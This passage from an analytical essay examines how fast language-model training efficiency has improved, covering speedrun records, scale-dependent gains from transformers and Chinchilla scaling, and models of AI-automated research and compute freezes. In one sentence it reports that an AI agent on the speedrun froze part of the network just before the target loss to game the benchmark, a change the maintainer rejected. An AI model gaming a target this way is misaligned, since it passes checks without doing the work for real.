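The early speedup came mostly from catching up with known techniques. METR attributed 6.7x of the speedup to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0x to adapted ones, and only 1.6x to ideas invented for the competition. One of those inventions was Muon, an optimiser (the part of the training procedure that adjusts the parameters), which developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project that tests the competition's ideas separately, trained a well-tuned standard model in 10 minutes 15 seconds with the older Adam optimiser and in 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, so Muon alone made training about 1.7 times as fast. The Adam version was more than four times as fast as the first record,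 which suggests that the 45-minute starting point was easy to beat.

Once the easy imports had run out, progress was steadier when measured against effort. In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimated that as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, each further 1% cut took about 16 hours of human work, with no clear rise. The estimate is rough because it relies on interviews with two contributors and AI-generated guesses about the rest. A constant percentage cut per hour of work gives exponential progress over time only if people keep putting in the same number of hours, and METR doubts that the hours needed for each 1% cut would stay constant over a wider range.

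The yearly rate depends mostly on the start date. Gundlach gets 1.61x a year by spreading a reduction in operations of nearly 30x over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. Spread over the 22 months of the competition, the same reduction would be about 6x a year. The longer period makes more sense because the starting program was a copy of a 2019 model and many of the imported techniques date from the years in between. But the 1.61x then describes a gap between two endpoints, as Patel and Han's figure does.

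His figure is also higher than his earlier retraining work implies. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun rate implies a 6.77x gain, while the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply 2.85x. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on this small model, that contributors have tuned their programs to the speedrun's target, and that the earlier experiments missed some innovations. All three seem likely. When METR had AI agents work on the speedrun, for instance, GPT-5.5 saved time by freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target loss. The competition's maintainer rejected the change as too brittle.

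A newer track of the competition counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. Faster code therefore doesn't help, and the gains are tiny. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents ran about 10,000 experiments and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whose code was the starting point for the speedrun, has made a similar comparison with the largest version of GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019. In January 2026 he used his own program, nanochat, to train a model that scored slightly higher on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. The training took 3.04 hours and cost about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in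 seven years, or about 2.5x a year.

Cheaper hardware accounts for some of this fall in price. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that the 600x consists of 6x from hardware, 2.5x from code that uses the hardware better, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. He says he didn't check this in detail.

Published estimates of training compute allow a rough check. Gundlach assumes that GPT-2 trained on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, which gives 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The nanochat documentation hosted by Mintlify puts the 3.04-hour run at 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 21 times less. Gundlach also estimates that the price of a unit of peak computing speed fell about 11-fold between the two generations of chips. Dividing the 600-fold fall in cost by these two factors leaves 600/(21 × 11) ≈ 2.6x for better use of the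 hardware.

| Cause | Byrnes's guess | From estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 11x |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5x | 2.6x |
| Fewer operations | 40x (5x algorithms, 8x data) | 21x |

Only the last row measures algorithmic progress as a compute multiplier. A 21-fold reduction over seven years is 1.54x a year. OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and Gundlach thinks his estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, which would put the rate between 1.3x and 1.8x a year.

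The three comparisons give 1.57x, 1.61x and 1.54x a year. The agreement is partly luck, since the speedrun holds its dataset fixed while the other two include gains from better data. Still, they suggest that at GPT-2 scale the number of operations needed for a fixed result has fallen by less than 3x a year.

Better use of hardware can't keep lowering the price for long because, as Byrnes notes, a chip can't run at more than 100% of its theoretical speed. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critical reply to the first version of his essay, lists the share of that speed that well-known training runs achieved. It was 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and about 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The commenter who posted the reply drafted most of it with an AI model, but Byrnes accepted that this share has hardly changed and revised his essay.

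A much larger estimate of the speedup since GPT-2, 707x, also circulates. METR attributes it to Whitfill and explains that it is the reduction in training time on fixed hardware, including gains from faster code and lower-precision arithmetic. His rate for operations alone, 1.6x to 1.7x a year, is close to Gundlach's. That compounds to 27x to 41x over seven years, so the remaining factor of roughly 20 must have come from doing the operations faster. Much of this factor may reflect how poorly a 2019 program would use a modern chip, which was not a problem for anyone training models in 2019.

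Nanochat has kept getting faster. The project's own table in a copy of nanochat shows 2.91 hours on 2 February, partly because of 8-bit arithmetic, and 2.76 hours three days later with a larger batch size. RepoPilot, which publishes machine-written summaries of software projects, lists 1.65 hours on 14 March, after a switch to a different dataset. Arithmetic with fewer bits saves time without reducing the number of operations, so this record mixes several kinds of progress and would need the same kind of breakdown.

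### How much of the progress is data

Patel and Han's results of 12.0x for data and 3.7x for recipes agree fairly well with Byrnes's guesses from seven months earlier. Besides the 8x and 5x for nanochat, he estimated that learning algorithms, excluding the transformer itself, had improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Patel and Han's experiment gives 24% a year for recipes.

Gundlach is less convinced that most progress is data progress. He thinks better data cut the number of training tokens needed to match the smallest GPT-2 by about 10x, because Karpathy matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with fewer than 10 billion tokens instead of an estimated 100 billion. But OpenAI had gone through a small dataset about ten times, and Gundlach says a larger dataset of the same quality could have avoided most of that waste. He estimates the gain from quality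 alone at 2x to 4x.

Repetition can hardly explain why OpenWebText did worse than newer datasets by 12.0x in Patel and Han's result, because it was large enough for their compute budgets. The choice of test could explain it. Newer datasets favour educational text, and developers filter them partly by checking which text improves scores on benchmarks like those in OLMES. Gundlach makes the same point about HellaSwag, where the newer text may resemble the questions more closely. Some of the 12.0x therefore probably comes from a better match between training text and test, and the figure would probably be smaller on a different test.

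Byrnes's critic observed that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched the HellaSwag scores of two open model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The critic found no algorithm in Gopher's paper that would explain the difference and took it as a sign of hidden progress in methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody has retrained the models with their datasets swapped, so either explanation could be right.

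## Improvements whose value depends on the amount of compute

The retraining experiments suggest that training becomes about 1.6x as efficient each year at the scale of GPT-2, well below the 3x a year estimated from published models. The small scale may be one reason for the difference. If a new method saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs, an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP misses most of the benefit at 10²⁵ FLOP. That would explain some of the gap between the two rates, but it would also mean that part of the 3x yearly gain comes from applying old inventions at a larger scale.

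### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose that an old method has a reducible loss of aC^−α and a new one has bC^−β, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. The new method's loss then falls faster as compute grows. To find the compute multiplier, take an old model trained with C and work out the compute, C′, that the new method needs to match it:

bC′^−β = aC^−α

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

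The multiplier is C/C′, which gives

multiplier = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the multiplier grows when compute grows and stops growing when compute does. Throughout, a, b, α and β, which describe the two methods completely, stay the same.

Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gain from replacing LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a kind of recurrent network that preceded transformers) with transformers grows with compute. They estimate that the multiplier of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year if compute follows the trend for notable models, which is 4.1x a year. The multiplier is therefore proportional to compute, C, raised to the power ln 1.63/ln 4.1, or about 0.35.

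The table starts from an arbitrary multiplier of 10. In the last column, compute stops growing after year 3.

| Year | Compute | Multiplier if compute keeps growing | Multiplier if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 17 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 69 | 43 | 43 |
| 4 | 283 | 71 | 43 |
| 5 | 1,159 | 115 | 43 |
| 6 | 4,750 | 188 | 43 |

In this example, nobody invents anything after year 0. A researcher who compared each year's model with the old method would still find an exponential gain of 63% a year, and would estimate that effective compute grew by 4.1 × 1.63 ≈ 6.7x a year. About a quarter of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, would look like algorithmic progress, but all of it would come from buying more compute.

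The formula also implies that the new method is worse than the old one below some amount of compute. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. They cite this dependence on scale as a reason to be cautious about their extrapolated gain of 22,000x.

### Small gains in small models

To find out where the 22,000x came from, Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a very small model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. For example, they replaced the optimiser Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, and went back to older ways of representing word order, of keeping signals between layers within a stable range, and of lowering the learning rate during training.

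No single change improved training efficiency by as much as 4x. Adam and the newer way of stabilising signals each improved it by about 2x, and most of the others by less than 1.5x. Together, the changes improved it by 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7x, so some of the changes probably solve the same problems.

The researchers then added estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested. These were 3x for better datasets, 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Even if all these gains multiply, the total stays below 100x, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained. Patel and Han's later gain of 3.7x from better recipes is similarly modest.

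### LSTMs and transformers at several sizes

The ablations had measured each change at a single small scale, so Gundlach and colleagues next trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They used eight widths, which gave transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11 million. They also trained a "retro" transformer, which uses components from the original 2017 design in place of the newer ones. They trained each model on 40 tokens of web text per parameter and put equal effort into tuning the learning rates of all three designs. They then subtracted the loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

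The modern and retro transformers had almost the same scaling exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 save about the same share of compute at every scale tested. The choice of optimiser also had little effect on the exponent. But the architectures differed, with an exponent of about 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. An LSTM needed 6.3x as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26x as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

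These exponents don't exactly reproduce the published growth rate of 63% a year. In the formula above, they give a power of 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28, so the multiplier grows by 48% a year. If C is the new model's compute instead of the old one's, the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39 and the multiplier grows by 73% a year. The published figure lies between the two, and the exponents are too uncertain for the difference to matter much.

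### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

The other large gain in this account came from correcting a mistake. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In the notation C = 6ND, their advice comes to

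N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Under the 2020 Kaplan rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that parameters and text should instead grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for ten times as much compute. This is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model it introduced. Other researchers later traced the error in the Kaplan rule to small experiments, parameters left out of the count, and a warm-up phase that was equally long in every training run.

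Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake by treating the Chinchilla scaling law as correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

At 10²³ FLOP, the Kaplan rule recommends about 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. This is a very large model trained on very little text, so the model-size term of the loss is only 0.06, while the data term is 0.37. With the best division between parameters and text, a developer could reach the same loss with 7.3 times less compute, about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. The same calculation gives very different multipliers at other scales.

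| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier from correcting the Kaplan rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2x |
| 10²² | 3.4x |
| 10²³ | 7.3x |
| 10²⁴ | 18x |

The two rules almost agree near 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer at that scale would have gained almost nothing from the correction. At much larger scales, the shortage of text under the Kaplan rule determines the loss. The data term then falls as C^−0.076, while with the best division of compute the whole reducible loss falls as C^−0.154. Putting these exponents into the general formula gives a power of 1 − 0.076/0.154 ≈ 0.51, so the multiplier grows with roughly the square root of compute. Dividing compute badly therefore increases the compute needed to reach a given loss, as a worse architecture would.

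These multipliers apply only to developers who followed the Kaplan rule exactly until 2022. Developers who had already trained on more text than it recommended gained less from the correction.

### The extrapolated total

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, though the largest training runs used far more. In the latest revision of their paper, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the correction of the Kaplan rule together account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly 1,300x. Everything else they include accounts for less than 3x.

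The paper's sensitivity range is 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. This range includes the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated, but its low end is 45 times smaller than their estimate. The paper's central figure is about 6.5 times smaller than theirs. Better data or many small, unmeasured innovations could explain that gap.

For small models, the researchers estimate a much smaller gain, only 20x in a decade at 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1.35x a year. Moore's law, which says the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given 32x over the same time. The common belief that algorithms improve much faster than hardware therefore seems true only for developers with a lot of compute.

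Many accounts of the paper still cite its first version, which put the total gain at 6,930x by 2023 and 21,400x by 2025. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, says in its summary that the two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the gains, which is the first version's figure for 2025. An Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026 uses 2.23x a year, the rate that corresponds to 6,930x. The revision halved the total for 2023 but did not change the argument.

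### Progress relative to what?

If multipliers depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The compute multiplier of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2x relative to dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token. Gundlach and colleagues write that a high rate measured from a fixed old algorithm "offers no guarantee of any progress at all relative to current models".

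The size of a one-time gain also depends on the reference algorithm. A method that is worth 2x relative to a transformer is worth 2^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 2.6x relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM benefits less from additional compute and so needs more of it to match the same improvement.

The growth rate of zero is less certain than the general point, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models save the same share of compute at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites two papers that found that the gain over dense transformers grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ too much to give a reliable growth rate, but if either paper is right, progress relative to dense transformers was not zero, and even more of past progress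 depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

A comparison with the methods of 2012 is of limited use for forecasting. A forecaster wants to know how much compute next year's methods will save relative to this year's, at the scale developers will use. The figure of 63% a year does not measure this, since it would appear in the data even if next year's methods were identical to this year's.

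### A long extrapolation from small experiments

The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, the scaling runs stayed below 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ FLOP for LSTMs. Since Gundlach and colleagues fitted their power laws only to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, the LSTM exponent comes from less than a tenfold range of compute. They then extrapolated by more than five orders of magnitude. An LSTM that matched a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP would need roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

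Small errors in the exponents change the multiplier greatly over such wide ranges of compute. With exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, the multiplier grows about 48-fold between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. If the true exponent for LSTMs were 0.075, it would grow only 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues that transformers were 20x to 50x as efficient as LSTMs at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper extrapolated an advantage of about 91x at the compute of 2017, which was below 10¹⁹ FLOP. This suggests that the advantage of transformers may grow more slowly than the fitted lines imply, though the outside estimate is rough.

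The total also combines two scaling laws with different exponents for transformers. The gain from transformers comes from experiments in which the exponent was about 0.093, and the gain from correcting the Kaplan rule comes from a formula in which it is 0.154. Different datasets and tokenization can explain the difference, but nobody has shown that the two gains can be multiplied at the same scale.

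The researchers may also not have found the best settings for the LSTM. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the fitted LSTM exponent, achieving the same improvement through compute alone would take about eight times as much compute. Other settings might matter as much, and Gundlach and colleagues say they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs.

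Better LSTM settings would not necessarily overturn the result. If they helped LSTMs equally at every size, the gap would shrink by a constant factor but still grow with compute. The exponent would change only if larger LSTMs had suffered more from poor settings than smaller ones. This is possible because the researchers used a single layer at every size, although one layer worked better than two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tested.

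A redesigned LSTM can scale well. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared transformers with xLSTM, a recent recurrent design that can be trained in parallel and borrows the transformer's feed-forward layers. They trained 672 models with budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, using the same data and training recipe for both designs. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every budget.

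These results warrant some caution because three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that hosts the xLSTM code. They also trained most models on passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which transformers need a lot of compute because the compute used by attention rises with the square of the length. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens.

The xLSTM result suggests that recurrence alone did not cause the old LSTM's poor scaling. Part of the gain credited to the transformer may come from features that designers could also have added to LSTMs. The result doesn't show that the old LSTM was better than it looked, since nobody had xLSTM in 2012.

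### Progress that larger training runs can't explain

Scale dependence can explain why newer models look increasingly efficient when compute is growing. It can't by itself explain improvement at a fixed amount of compute, because an old invention's efficiency multiplier changes only when compute does. Epoch AI's newsletter says in passing, without giving figures, that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likelier cause. Ho and colleagues' comparisons of models with about the same training budget also suggest improvement. Uncounted compute may explain part of those gains, but larger training runs of the models themselves cannot.

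The speed at which followers match older results is equally hard to attribute to scale. Reaching a given loss takes a fixed amount of compute with an LSTM and a smaller fixed amount with a transformer, so the switch saves compute only once. If developers who already use transformers keep reaching the same score with less compute, they must be changing something else. MIRI compared models from 2023 to 2025, long after the switch to transformers.

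The evidence on whether recent improvements depend on scale is limited. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of compute on benchmark scores between 2022 and 2025, but their estimates did not rule out a large one. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and did not study post-training.

The value of better data could rise or fall with compute. Patel and Han suspected that filtering helps small models most. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that removing poor text becomes less useful as compute increases, until it is best to keep everything. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which careful data selection made the loss fall faster than a power law.

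There are reasons to expect post-training to yield larger gains at larger scale. Reasoning models learn partly by attempting problems with answers that a computer can check and repeating whatever worked, so a model that almost never solves a problem has little to repeat. Epoch AI makes a similar point in its newsletter about GPT-2, on which this kind of training would probably have been a waste of time. Forethought also thinks that such methods depend on scale, but says that there is no conclusive evidence and that a clean experiment would be hard to design. Post-training builds on many earlier choices, and its main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

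### How scale affects discovery

Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise. In the first version's figures, replacing an LSTM with a transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of more than 100 at 10²³ FLOP. A researcher limited to small experiments might have found the smaller saving interesting but would have had no reason to expect the larger one. Some methods may even make small models worse and large ones better, and such a researcher would discard them. Conversely, many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 and is quoted in Epoch AI's newsletter.

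Forethought describes two ways research might work. In the first, researchers draw improvements from a fixed pool, and each is worth the same at any scale. More compute lets them run more experiments but doesn't make any single improvement easier to notice. In the second, larger training runs give researchers new pools of improvements whose value was too small to detect before. A weakly tuned version of a new method can then beat a well-tuned old one, so finding improvements takes less skill. If research works the second way, the historical rate of discovery partly reflects the growth of compute.

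Using the paper's first version, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with growing compute, but only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. These are gains of about 3.5x and 1.9x a year. Even the slower rate is well above the 1.35x a year implied by Gundlach and colleagues' own figure of 20x in a decade at that scale. Nearly all of the slower gain comes from the switch to transformers, so a constant-compute forecast based on that rate assumes that researchers will find something comparable every several years.

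Forethought allows that future progress at constant compute could still be fast. If each scale has its own set of possible improvements, there may be more to find at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP than at the scales researchers have already searched. Past rates would then be a poor guide to future ones, which weakens slow forecasts as much as fast ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for such methods.

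The distinction affects proposals to limit AI development. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and that governments would therefore also have to restrict research on algorithms. At 3x a year, models trained at the cap would match today's 10²⁵ FLOP models in about two years. At the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured in small models, it would take about five. Forethought argues that a compute cap would work better than its supporters assume, and that the case for restricting research is weaker. But five years is still not very long, and neither rate comes from developers who had spent years trying to get the most out of 10²⁴ FLOP.

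The reverse policy, slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow, looks harder to carry out. The proposal *AI 2040* would do this while training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought argues that if many improvements depend on scale, their advantages would become larger and more obvious with every increase in compute. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might now need a hundred times less compute than an LSTM for the same performance, and researchers would notice a difference that large.

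## Whether the gains would continue if compute stopped growing

Compute has never stopped growing, so no one has been able to observe directly whether algorithmic progress would continue without that growth. As methods improved, training compute and the other inputs to research all grew. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's total AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year.

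Most of a company's research compute goes to experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of models it released and 90% for experiments. A freeze on compute growth would therefore limit experiments as well as final training runs. It would also limit the number of AI systems that could work as researchers.

### When ideas get harder to find

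To predict what constant inputs would yield, economists use a model of how research effort turns into progress. Let A be the efficiency of methods and R the research effort. The rate of improvement is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant, and λ describes how much extra effort helps, with a value below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^−β. If research effort stays constant, this rate falls as A rises, so methods keep improving but more and more slowly. Research effort would have to keep growing for progress to stay exponential at a constant rate.

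The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort. When efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough figure of threefold growth a year for both, which gives a return of 1.

Progress need not slow in a compute freeze if it also increases research effort. When better methods halve the compute needed to run AI systems, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research and R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows if below 1.

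The table illustrates this for λ = 1 and methods that initially improve 3x a year. In the second column, research effort never grows and β is 1. In the other columns, AI systems do all the research with a fixed supply of compute.

| Years into the freeze | Constant effort | AI research, return of 0.8 | AI research, return of 1 | AI research, return of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1x | 2.6x | 3x | 3.4x |
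| 2 | 3.2x | 5.8x | 9x | 15x |
| 5 | 6.5x | 32x | 243x | 2.7 million x |
| 10 | 12x | 197x | 59,049x | – |

With a return of 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about five and a half years. This can't happen, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to stop the acceleration first.

Growth is steadily exponential only when the return is exactly 1. Expecting methods to keep improving at 3x a year through a compute freeze therefore assumes that the growing supply of AI researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Over a short period, a return close to 1 would be hard to distinguish from a return of exactly 1. With a return of 1.07, for example, methods would be 11 times as efficient after two years instead of 9 times.

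### Two conditions for acceleration

AI systems don't yet do all the research, though their share is growing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this partial automation. The number of human researchers and the compute for running AI researchers both stay fixed. Research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do, and slow progress on one task holds back the rest. For progress to accelerate, two conditions must hold:

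1. AI must become cheaper to run quickly enough on the tasks it can already do. Otherwise, as AI takes on more tasks, the same limited supply of AI labour only spreads more thinly.
2. The share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink quickly enough. Otherwise, cheap AI labour has to wait for people.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. In the long run, progress accelerates if the lower of the two returns is above 1, slows if it is below 1, and settles into growth at a constant rate if it is exactly 1.

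The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, or 0.92/0.86, which gives 1.07 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The growth rates are continuous, so efficiency grows about 2.5x a year and staff about 2.4x. For the share of tasks that AI can do, the return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate combines the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long research tasks take people. The key measure of how common long tasks are comes from only 15 tasks that took more than four hours.

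Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37% only efficiency grew too slowly, in 7% only the share of automated tasks did, and in 7% both did. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. The result shows that the available numbers are compatible with either outcome. Steady exponential growth would need a return of exactly 1, so the simulations do not favour it as a middle outcome.

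The central estimate of 1.07 also depends on how Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth. The fall in the price of running models gets half the weight, and the language-model, ImageNet and scale-independent estimates get a sixth each. If all four had equal weight, the efficiency return would be 0.92, just below the threshold. With the original weights, using the revised language-model estimate instead of the first version would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.14.

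The definition of research effort matters more. Tadepalli divides by the growth of staff alone. An alternative calculation in the same paper also counts the compute used for experiments, which raises the growth rate of effort to about 1.15 and lowers the efficiency return to 0.92/1.15 = 0.80.

Other published estimates of the return range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Chan and colleagues use estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that after full automation, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months if the return stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress.

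Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already adds enough research effort. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic employees reported being about four times as productive with AI after an improvement of 16 points since early 2025, which is only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point is rising. On these numbers, AI assistance would not yet keep progress from slowing if compute stopped growing.

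### Methods that need larger training runs

In Tadepalli's model, "compute" means only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out limits on experiments and training runs. If total compute stopped growing, experiments and training runs would stop growing too, and even a return above 1 would not be enough to sustain the gains if either became a bottleneck.

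Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the training limit in an appendix. The usual model says that capability equals effective compute, A × T, where T is training compute and A is the efficiency of methods. For contrast, they consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T stays at 100, in arbitrary units. Raising A from 50 to 100 raises capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more, because no training run is large enough to use the better methods. If compute is frozen, capability therefore rises until A reaches T and then stalls. Automated research could not prevent this, because its discoveries would add nothing until compute grew.

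The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. The gap between LSTMs and transformers has to be extrapolated a long way, so Cunningham and colleagues go too far when they say that Gundlach and colleagues' work shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. But if the value of methods grows at all with scale, part of past progress would not continue at constant compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that capability would stall. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that made the most of small training runs. They also couldn't have tested methods that only worked at scales they had not reached. Under a lasting freeze, researchers would have more reason to use their existing compute well, and they might find methods that did so ever better. Academic laboratories already do this to some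 extent. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors look for ways to save whatever is scarce. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that such methods exist or how much compute they would save.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Frozen compute would matter less if more or better researchers could make up for a lack of experiments, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of this in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using much more compute per employee, the company can probably substitute one for the other easily.

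The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research labour can replace compute. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute. At values between zero and 1, extra researchers help, but fixed compute eventually limits how far they can raise research effort. Above 1, a growing supply of researchers can keep raising research effort even when compute is fixed.

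Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory results from 27 yearly observations of companies. When they measured research compute in total operations, the elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee when the price of compute fell by 1% relative to wages. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

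The two measures differ because the largest models kept growing. A unit of compute became much cheaper, but an experiment close to the size of the largest model became more expensive. Measured by the price of a unit of compute, companies replaced labour with something that was getting cheaper, but measured by the cost of a near-largest experiment, they spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

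Neither number is very reliable. The first fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the estimates as "qualitatively similar", but the change moved the number from above the threshold of 1 to below it. Still, 0.89 is close enough to 1 that the difference may be noise.

The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The regression also uses training compute to explain a figure calculated from training compute, so a close fit means little. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. OpenAI's division of compute is also unclear. If 90% of its research and development compute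 went to experiments, as in the estimate above, research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. The two figures may define experiments differently.

### The compute behind past inventions

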